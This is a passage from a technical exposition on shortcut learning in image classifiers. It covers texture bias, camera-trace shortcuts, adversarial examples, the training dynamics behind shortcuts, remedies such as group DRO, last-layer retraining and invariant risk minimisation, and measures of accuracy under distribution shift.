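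A network can rely too heavily on one property of the object itself, as well as on separate cues such as scenery and hospital tokens. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9 percent of people's answers and 22.1 percent of those from ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

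The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave the shape answer 81 percent of the time. The same architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but shape is rarely needed to classify ordinary photographs. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet images. When it was trained and tested on the repainted images, that figure fell to 10 percent.

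### Traces of the camera

A person can guess that grass might matter to a cow detector and then test for it, but other cues are invisible. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They found that the similarity between two images' numbers depends on the camera model and file compression as well as on what the images show.

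Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this to the training data. Cameras and compression settings leave faint marks in the pixels, and people photograph different subjects in different ways. On the web, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The marks therefore help predict the caption or label, so a network can lower its training loss by using them.

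To test this explanation, they strengthened the correlation. They recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 different settings, assigned one setting to each class, and varied the share of images that received their class's setting. As that share grew, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way and fell on ordinary ones, as expected of a shortcut. The networks also became more sensitive to marks they had not manipulated, including those that reveal the camera's make.

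The correlation is weak in the original ImageNet and has only a mild effect on a network trained on it. Reducing the network's sensitivity can still help. When Stojnić and colleagues added random blurring, colour changes and greyscale conversion to training, a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4 to 30.0 percent. These alterations may also have helped for other reasons, since sketches have little colour. But encoders that are sensitive to such marks are better at telling AI-generated images from photographs.

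Models trained on captions also learn other associations. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had VLMs rank a collection of face photographs by how well each one matched a word, then compared the top-ranked photographs with the whole collection. For the word "good", one model ranked smiling faces disproportionately high. Researchers using this method don't have to guess beforehand what to look for. But it relies on a captioning program to describe the images, so it would probably miss something as faint as the trace a camera leaves in a photograph.

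### Testing for a concept

These studies show ways in which networks fall short of a concept. It is harder to show that a network has one. A perceptual concept is a capacity to recognise a kind of thing across changes of setting, appearance and viewpoint that do not alter its kind. For a pedestrian detector, the definition suggests four tests:

- **Background:** Put the same pedestrian on a street, on a beach and in snow. The answer should stay yes. Then remove the pedestrian and keep the street, and it should become no.
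- **Parts:** Hide the legs behind a parked car, or add an umbrella. The answer should stay yes.
- **Rendering:** Show the pedestrian as a silhouette, a drawing or an infrared image. The answer should stay yes wherever people still recognise the figure.
- **Counterfactual edit:** Change only what decides the matter, for example by replacing a person in a coat with the same coat on a stand. The answer should change.

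Some of the edits must change the correct answer, because a detector that always outputs "yes" would pass any test that only requires its answer to stay the same. People also need to judge the edited images, since an image they are unsure about has no intended answer.

Testing a network in new settings is not enough to expose every shortcut either. Zech and colleagues warn that a network for detecting a collapsed lung may learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. Such a network could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not been treated yet. Removing only the tube from the image would expose the shortcut.

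The cue-conflict pictures test whether a network follows shape when texture suggests a different object, and researchers dispute what the results show. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture often filled the background as well as the object, which favoured texture answers from the networks. People answered by clicking on outline icons of the objects, which may have favoured shape answers.

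Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the cue-conflict pictures are hard to recognise. When networks could choose among all their usual labels, convolutional ones named the shape in 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent, on average. They also criticise scoring networks by the ratio of shape to texture answers, because a network that names 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that names 80 and 20 percent.

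Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time in photographs from 16 everyday categories, instead of making two kinds conflict. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a fine one also breaks up local shapes. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model kept. CLIP is a VLM trained to match images with captions.

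| | Coarse shuffle (3 × 3) | Fine shuffle (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, by their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in an image, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the difference between 80 and 28 percent may therefore reflect how much information each method removed.

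The result is also compatible with the earlier one, because a network may follow texture when the cues conflict and still recognize objects when texture is faint. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again finds that standard networks mostly follow texture in cue-conflict images, and that networks trained with language guidance follow shape more.

The basic ResNet-50 clearly falls short of people's perceptual concepts, because fine shuffling ruins its accuracy on pictures that people can mostly still recognise. CLIP does as well as people on these 16 categories. But a network that ignored how parts are arranged would also lose little accuracy from shuffling, so CLIP's high scores don't prove that it uses an object's overall shape. Showing that would require changing the arrangement in ways that change what the object is, then checking that CLIP's answer changes too.

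### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda. After a change too small for people to notice, a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

Finding such a change takes much the same calculation as training, except that the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels, to lower the loss on a wrong label, $t$:

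$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;\ell\big(f_w(x'),\,t\big)$$

In words, this is the image within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that the network most readily labels $t$. (A network is locally robust at an image if no change within the set distance alters its output.)

A tiny change can be enough because its effects add up. Suppose one step in a network computes a weighted sum of all 360,960 pixels in a SMIRK image, with weights of equal size but varying sign. Random noise mostly cancels out in this sum. If an attacker instead shifts each pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the sum, nothing cancels and the effect is about 600 times as large (the square root of the number of pixels). Real networks are more complicated, but Buckner describes a similar accumulation of small differences through their layers.

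Many adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, even into giving the same wrong label, which researchers did not at first expect. Adversarial patterns can also work on physical objects. In one experiment that Buckner describes, when a man wore glasses with a printed pattern, face-recognition software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time. Such failures show that a detector's answers depend on something other than what people see. They are little guide to a car's everyday error rate, because ordinary streets seldom contain patterns that somebody has optimised against a particular detector.

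Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this something is often real information about the label. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

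It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.5, and an attacker can lower that agreement by 0.8. Under attack, the agreement becomes $-0.3$, so the feature points to the wrong label on average. The feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not penalize a network for relying on such features.

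Their most striking experiment tests whether non-robust features carry real information:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph imperceptibly until a standard network labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

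To a person, the new training set appears randomly labelled. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs well. Only the imperceptible patterns connected the altered images to their labels, so the same patterns must also help to identify cats in unaltered photographs. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since different networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is a human-centred problem. Ears and a tail are no more natural to a standard classifier than any other equally predictive pattern, so it is a mistake to expect it to use the features that people use.

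This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some do not exploit useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The useful features may also be closer to human perception than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

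For a car, the more important limit is that the test photographs came from the same collection as the original training photographs. As with any i.i.d. test, the result may not hold for a new camera or another country. A hospital's metal token is a useful feature in the same sense, since it can help predict labels for images from the same collection but may not help elsewhere.

### Artefacts and real patterns

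Buckner accepts that the features are predictive and asks whether they are real properties of things or artefacts. A lens flare, for example, can be useful for prediction, but it comes from the camera's optics rather than the scene. The camera traces are also artefacts, because they correlate with football but come from how the picture was made. Elephant skin is a real property of elephants, even though a network that relies on it alone will misclassify a cat with elephant skin. It is unclear whether the patterns in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues are real properties or artefacts.

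Buckner connects the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined the colour "grue" as green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet people expect future emeralds to be green. The stars and moons pose the same problem on a small scale, since the training images can be sorted correctly by either shape or location.

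The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity to favour properties that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting human categories in practice but does not show that other categories would fail. In subjects such as protein folding, progress may depend on features that people cannot perceive. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning, to help researchers decide which of these features to rely on.

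The features a pedestrian detector uses need to keep predicting pedestrians wherever the car drives, whether or not people can perceive those features. Engineers can test this by changing the camera, the place and the weather. An imperceptible feature that kept predicting pedestrians through all these changes would be reasonable to use, although an attacker could still exploit it if it is not robust to deliberate manipulation of the input.

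### Human categories and human-like models

Learning from statistical regularities does not rule out having concepts, since people also learn categories partly from regularities. Geirhos and colleagues note, for example, that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings. When those surroundings are missing, however, people's answers suffer much less than a network's. Whether a learner has a concept depends on which regularities it has picked up and whether they hold when conditions change.

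Networks and people also seem to share some judgements of appearance. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled as objects. When asked to choose the label a machine would give, people did better than chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but cannot distinguish this from what things are. The coat on a stand would test whether a network can make that distinction.

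Two studies from 2025 compare how people and models organise objects. In one, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from models about which of three objects was the odd one out. From these they derived 66 interpretable dimensions that describe 1,854 objects and group them much as people do. This is good evidence that the models relate kinds of things to one another in a human-like way, but weaker evidence that they have perceptual concepts as defined here, because a model may judge pedestrians to be more like cyclists than like lamp posts and still miss a pedestrian at dusk.

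People organise objects at several levels, from fine distinctions between similar things to broad ones such as living and non-living. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models did not capture all of these levels. When the researchers adjusted the models to match human similarity judgements, the models agreed better with people and also did better on out-of-distribution tests. This suggests that how a model organises categories is connected to how well it recognises things under changed conditions.

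## Why training settles on shortcuts

Any rule that reproduces the training labels lowers the training loss, so a shortcut can lower it as much as the intended rule can. Networks sometimes learn a shortcut because it predicts the training labels better than the intended cue does. But they also learn shortcuts when the intended cue predicts the labels perfectly, and chance partly determines which shortcuts they learn. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about another.

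### When the shortcut predicts better

Suppose a detector can use two yes-or-no cues, the background and the figure's shape. A rule that uses only the background is right in 95 percent of training images, while one that uses only shape is right in 90 percent, because some figures are distant or half hidden. Both labels are equally common, and the two cues err independently.

Combining the cues does not improve accuracy. They conflict in 14 percent of images, and the background is right in about two thirds of those, so the most accurate rule always follows the background. If the correlation later reverses, so that the background agrees with the label in only 5 percent of images, this rule will be right 5 percent of the time, while a rule based on shape alone would still be right 90 percent of the time.

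More images from the same distribution would not change this result, because the background rule is the best one for that distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. One of their examples is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph, in which case a network needs the ink to get the best possible i.i.d. score.

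In pedestrian detection, by contrast, the person is usually in plain view, which is enough to determine the label whatever the background. Networks learn shortcuts even in such tasks, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the hair determines whether the label is "blond", yet networks trained to predict this label also rely on the person's gender.

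### When the intended cue is perfect

A model with only two weights shows how training can start to favor a shortcut. Each image has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature, $x_1$, always equals $y$. The shortcut, $x_2$, equals $4y$ in 95 percent of images and $-4y$ in the other 5 percent. The model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts the label from its sign.

The margin, $m=y(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, is positive when the answer is right and larger when the model is more confident. Training minimises the average logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Each image pulls on the weights with a strength of $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is one half when both weights are zero. With a step size of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent therefore gives

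$$w_1=0.1\times\tfrac12\times 1=0.05$$

$$w_2=0.1\times\tfrac12\times(0.95\times4-0.05\times4)=0.18$$

An ordinary image now has a margin of $0.05+0.72=0.77$, and an exception has a margin of $0.05-0.72=-0.67$. The model misclassifies every exception, although a perfect cue was available from the start, because the shortcut's larger size outweighed its errors during training.

If training continues, the shortcut's weight $w_2$ rises for about 30 steps, to 0.64. By then the ordinary images have margins of about 3, and each one's gradient is a tenth of its initial size. The exceptions still have large losses, so their combined gradient starts to exceed that of the ordinary images, and $w_2$ falls. But the model gets every exception wrong for more than 200 steps. In the long run $w_2$ settles near 0.37 while the core feature's weight $w_1$ keeps growing, so the core feature decides every answer.

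Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) prove in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that, for this kind of task, the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving that influence therefore requires squaring the training time. The influence shrinks more slowly when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label.

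### Why large networks keep the shortcut

Engineers often stop training long before such a recovery is complete. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on Waterbirds, a data set they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 of the images show waterbirds on land.

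The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies worst. A ResNet-50 whose training was stopped early reached 93.8 percent on average but 6.7 percent on its worst group. The two-weight model behaves much the same way after one step.

Longer training helped less than expected from the small model. After full training, the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 percent on the worst group. It had largely memorised the exceptions instead of learning a rule that would cover new ones.

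Puli and colleagues explain why gradient descent can prefer this. Once every training answer is right, larger weights always lower the logistic loss further. As the weights grow, their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every image a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight model this solution is $(1,0)$, which uses only the core feature and has a sum of squared weights of 1.

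Now give the model 298 further inputs that contain only random noise, and 100 training images, of which five are exceptions. A cheaper solution becomes available:

1. A shortcut weight of 0.25 gives every ordinary image a margin of 1. Its square is only 0.0625.
2. The exceptions now have margins of $-1$, so each needs 2 more.
3. Weights that match one exception's own noise pattern can supply this, because they change that image's score about 17 times as much as they typically change any other (the square root of 298). Treating all five exceptions this way adds about 0.07 to the squared weights.

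The shortcut weight must be somewhat larger to offset the side effects on ordinary images, but the total stays well below 1. The memorised noise patterns don't recur in new images, so the model relies on the shortcut for new exceptions and gets them wrong.

Puli and colleagues trained a model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90 percent of the time. The model classified all the training data correctly but got less than 40 percent right when the correlation was reversed. They also proved that this can happen in models with fewer weights than training examples.

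Nagarajan and colleagues find that a shortcut can also keep a model's weights smaller without any noise inputs. Classifying more images correctly tends to require larger weights, even when the features are good. A model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the core features only to fit the few exceptions, which they call a geometric skew. The slow recovery in the two-weight model is a statistical skew. To isolate this second effect, they took a balanced data set and copied the images that fit the shortcut until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying adds no new points to fit, so it creates no geometric skew, but networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the shortcut.

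In the two-weight model, the core feature is as easy to compute as the shortcut, but in photographs a figure's shape is probably harder to compute than the colour of the ground. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature. They gave networks one simple feature that could predict the label with 95 percent accuracy and many complex features that could each predict it perfectly.

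The networks scored about 95 percent. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the images, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the level of random guessing. Yet networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 percent, so they could learn the complex ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such demonstrations had used partly artificial data, where it is easier to say what counts as a feature. They give a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for small networks. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real-world shortcuts are the simple features.

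Gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is one explanation for why a network fails to learn the better feature later, which simplicity bias alone does not explain. Once a network classifies an image correctly with high confidence, that image barely affects the weights, so the network can learn little else from it. This happened to the ordinary images after 30 steps. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. In one of their examples, shifting the data points slightly made it possible to separate two classes by horizontal position alone. The network then ignored vertical position, which it had used before the shift.

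These mechanisms can operate together, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single one explains every failure. The proofs cover linear models or simplified networks, so they show that each mechanism is possible but not how much it contributes to a real detector's errors.

### Equal scores, different networks

If the training data alone determined which rule a network learns, two networks trained on the same data would fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images. They compared the networks on ordinary test images, artificially damaged copies of those images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The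 table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ordinary scores were almost identical, but for ResNet-50 the scores on pixelated images varied more than 20 times as much. A network's ordinary score was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged images. Even where average scores were close, the networks made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers for 51 percent of ObjectNet images, compared with 25 percent of ordinary images from the same classes.

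D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with nearly equal i.i.d. scores. Even if one of these networks has learned the intended rule, the procedure may return a different one. They found this problem in ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, whose performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

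The random seed explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. All the ResNet-50s did badly on pixelated images. Their accuracy fell by an average of 56 points, far more than the 2.4-point spread between them. Most of the loss must come from something the networks share, such as the training data, the architecture or the biases of gradient descent.

Training settings also matter. Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the step size) and the penalty on large weights. Larger values of both worked better in the runs they compared. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, added artificial shortcuts to images and found that convolutional networks relied on them less at lower learning rates. Together, these results from different tasks suggest that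 no single setting is safe for every task.

### Reweighting the groups

If engineers know which images are exceptions, they can make those images count for more in training. In the two-weight model, when the exceptions together count as much as the ordinary images, the shortcut's average agreement with the label is zero. The first training step then sets the weights to $(0.05, 0)$, and the model classifies every image correctly.

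A large network can undo this benefit by memorising. Once it fits every image, the exceptions have almost no loss left, so extra weight on them makes little difference. Sagawa and colleagues found this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group $g$ currently has the highest average:

$$\min_w\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big]$$

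With ordinary settings, group DRO reached 76.9 percent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. On CelebA it reached 41.1 percent, the same as standard training. Adding a penalty on large weights strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data raised the figures to 84.6 and 86.7 percent. Standard training with the same kind of penalty reached only 21.3 and 37.8 percent, because it sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups to do well on average. High worst-group accuracy therefore required both the group objective and the limit on memorising.

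Group DRO needs a group label on every training image. For Waterbirds that means marking each background as land or water, so somebody must already know that the background is the shortcut.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether shortcut learning damages those features or only how the last layer weights them. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. The network had learned to recognise the birds well, but the backgrounds had overridden what it learned about them.

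This held even for a network that saw no exceptions in training. It scored 38.4 percent with backgrounds and 94 percent without them. Both networks had first learned from ImageNet, which includes many birds, so Waterbirds was not their only source of bird features.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore reduce reliance on shortcuts by keeping the earlier layers fixed and replacing the last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.9 percent.

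Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles and found that networks used only the digits. Kirichenko and colleagues qualified this finding on simplicity bias. They found that when the digit did not match the label in 1 percent of training images, a new last layer could recover the vehicle with high accuracy. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked for some simpler pictures but less well for vehicles.

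Retraining the last layer cannot supply features that the earlier layers never learned. Retraining only that layer on the repainted ImageNet photographs raised the share of shape answers on the cue-conflict pictures from 21 to 34 percent, while training the whole network on those photographs gave 81 percent. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

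The balanced set also requires group labels, though far fewer than group DRO does. The engineers still have to know which shortcut to balance the data against.

### Remedies without group labels

Just Train Twice trains one network normally, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. Training does not require group labels, but researchers normally use them on a validation set to choose the method's settings. When Puli and colleagues removed those labels too, the method's accuracy on the worst group of CelebA was 53.3 percent, below the 57.5 percent of standard training.

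Puli and colleagues instead change the loss to penalise margins above a certain size, which pushes all images towards the same margin. In the two-weight model, ordinary images have a margin of $w_1+4w_2$ and exceptions have a margin of $w_1-4w_2$, so the model can make them equal only by setting $w_2=0$ and ignoring the shortcut.

Four versions of this method, all trained without group labels, scored between 74.5 and 78.7 percent on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 69.1 percent for standard training. One version is a penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to counter gradient starvation. The argument assumes a core feature that determines the label, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement in cases such as the ink marks, where the shortcut adds information.

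The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Results for standard training alone range from 60.0 to 74.9 percent across papers, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

| Method | Use of group labels | Worst group | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Equal margins (best version) | None | 78.7% | Puli and colleagues |
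| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Retraining and choosing settings | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

Knowing the shortcut helps a lot on this benchmark. The best method without group labels closes only a small part of the gap.

### Learning from several environments

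Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires engineers to know which environment each training image comes from, such as which city or hospital, but not what the shortcut is. It relies on the shortcut's reliability varying between environments. If the background agrees with the label 95 percent of the time in one city and 80 percent in another, the best weight for the background differs between the two cities, while the best weight for a stable cue stays the same.

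IRM therefore looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single final classifier $\beta$ is the best choice in every environment $e$. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the objective as

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R^e(\Phi,\beta')\;\text{ for every }e$$

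where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$ and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in a linear setting this succeeds only if there are more environments than independent ways the unstable features can vary. This condition is demanding because most practical data sets have no more than three or four training environments, as Nagarajan and colleagues note. In the non-linear case, a network can nearly satisfy the objective and match the ideal classifier on the training environments, yet get almost everything wrong when the correlations reverse.

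The full objective is also hard to solve, so engineers use an approximation. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the approximation can miss stable cues even in very simple problems and can generalise worse than standard training.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) argues that IRM can beat standard training when the relation between image and label varies a lot between environments, for example because a hidden common cause affects both. But it adds that many popular test sets may resemble covariate shift, where IRM offers less benefit.

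*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made the broadest early comparison. Its test suite, DomainBed, covered nine methods, including IRM, group DRO and standard training, on seven data sets, including one of camera-trap photographs. For each test, the researchers held back one environment and trained on the rest. After training 45,900 networks, they found that carefully implemented standard training matched or beat the alternatives. On PACS, a data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, standard training averaged 85.7 percent accuracy, against 84.5 percent for the best earlier published result.

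Part of that advantage came from a larger network than most earlier work had used and from random changes to the training images. The comparison also exposed a problem with how researchers choose settings. Without data from the new environment, they cannot directly tell which settings will work there, and some earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen theirs. Three years later, *ERM++* (2023) showed that standard training, with more tuning, again outperformed the recent methods on DomainBed.

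Specialised methods thus gain a lot on Waterbirds and little on DomainBed. This is probably because Waterbirds methods are trained with labels that identify the shortcut, on data that include every combination of bird and background in the test. In DomainBed, the test environment is new, and training includes no information about what will change. A self-driving car in an unfamiliar city is closer to the DomainBed case. Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the DomainBed result may only mean that nobody had yet found a substantially better method, so it does not vindicate standard training.

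### Generated backgrounds

Image generators offer another way to break a correlation, by producing the missing exceptions. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. One model finds the bird in a training photograph, and another traces its outline.
2. An image generator paints four new backgrounds around the unchanged bird, from prompts such as "lake" or "forest".
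3. The network learns to compute similar features for versions of the same bird on different backgrounds.
4. Group DRO then trains the network to classify the birds.

The method reached 92.5 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, about the same as the 92.3 percent reported for last-layer retraining. On MetaShift, another data set with misleading contexts, it did better than last-layer retraining, with 81.7 percent compared to 72.8 percent. Without the third step, the Waterbirds score fell to 89.6 percent, so the extra images alone do not account for the whole result.

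The method uses group labels and assumes that the background is the shortcut. It would not break a correlation with a feature of the object itself, such as its texture, because the generator leaves the object unchanged. It also depends on the model that finds the object in the first step. If the method is used to train a pedestrian detector, that model must already find pedestrians, and any it misses will not appear in front of new backgrounds.

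## How much accuracy is lost under distribution shift

Researchers built Waterbirds to expose one particular shortcut, so error rates on it are a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector would lose if it were moved to another city. Tests where the shift has an everyday cause, such as a new batch of photographs or a different camera angle, give better estimates. The measured losses range from almost nothing to complete failure, depending on the model and on what changed.

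The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, i.i.d. accuracy minus OOD accuracy. The drop is 37 percentage points for the detector that finds 97 percent of pedestrians by day and 60 percent at night. Worst-group accuracy, used in the Waterbirds studies, also reveals failures that an average hides. It is zero for the detector that scores 99.9 percent overall but misses every pedestrian at night.

Both measures tend to improve when a model gets better at its task, so neither shows whether the model has become less sensitive to the shift. Effective robustness, an idea that came from an attempt to repeat the ImageNet test, corrects for this.

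### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images and tried to keep everything else the same. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period from Flickr, the source of many of the originals, and paid crowd workers to select images under the original instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

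Chance cannot explain a loss of this size, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one percentage point. Overfitting to the old test set also seems unlikely to explain it. Researchers had been choosing settings by their scores on that test set for almost a decade, which could have fitted their models too closely to those particular images. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because they had gone through the most tuning, but they lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

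That leaves a subtle difference between the two sets of images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models almost exactly matched their original scores, so the loss seems to come from slight differences in which photographs were selected. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that people can do equally well on both sets. The loss therefore counts as brittleness, even though nobody designed the new test to be hard.

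### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new score against its old one, the points lay close to a straight line. In percent,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\times\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set went with slightly more than one point on the new one. Researchers found similar linear relationships for other shifts, and John Miller and colleagues named the pattern "accuracy on the line" in a 2021 paper.

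Effective robustness, which Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a model's distance above such a line. Fang and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{i.i.d.}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a function fitted to ordinary models, which predicts OOD accuracy from i.i.d. accuracy. Take ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with the line above as $\beta$:

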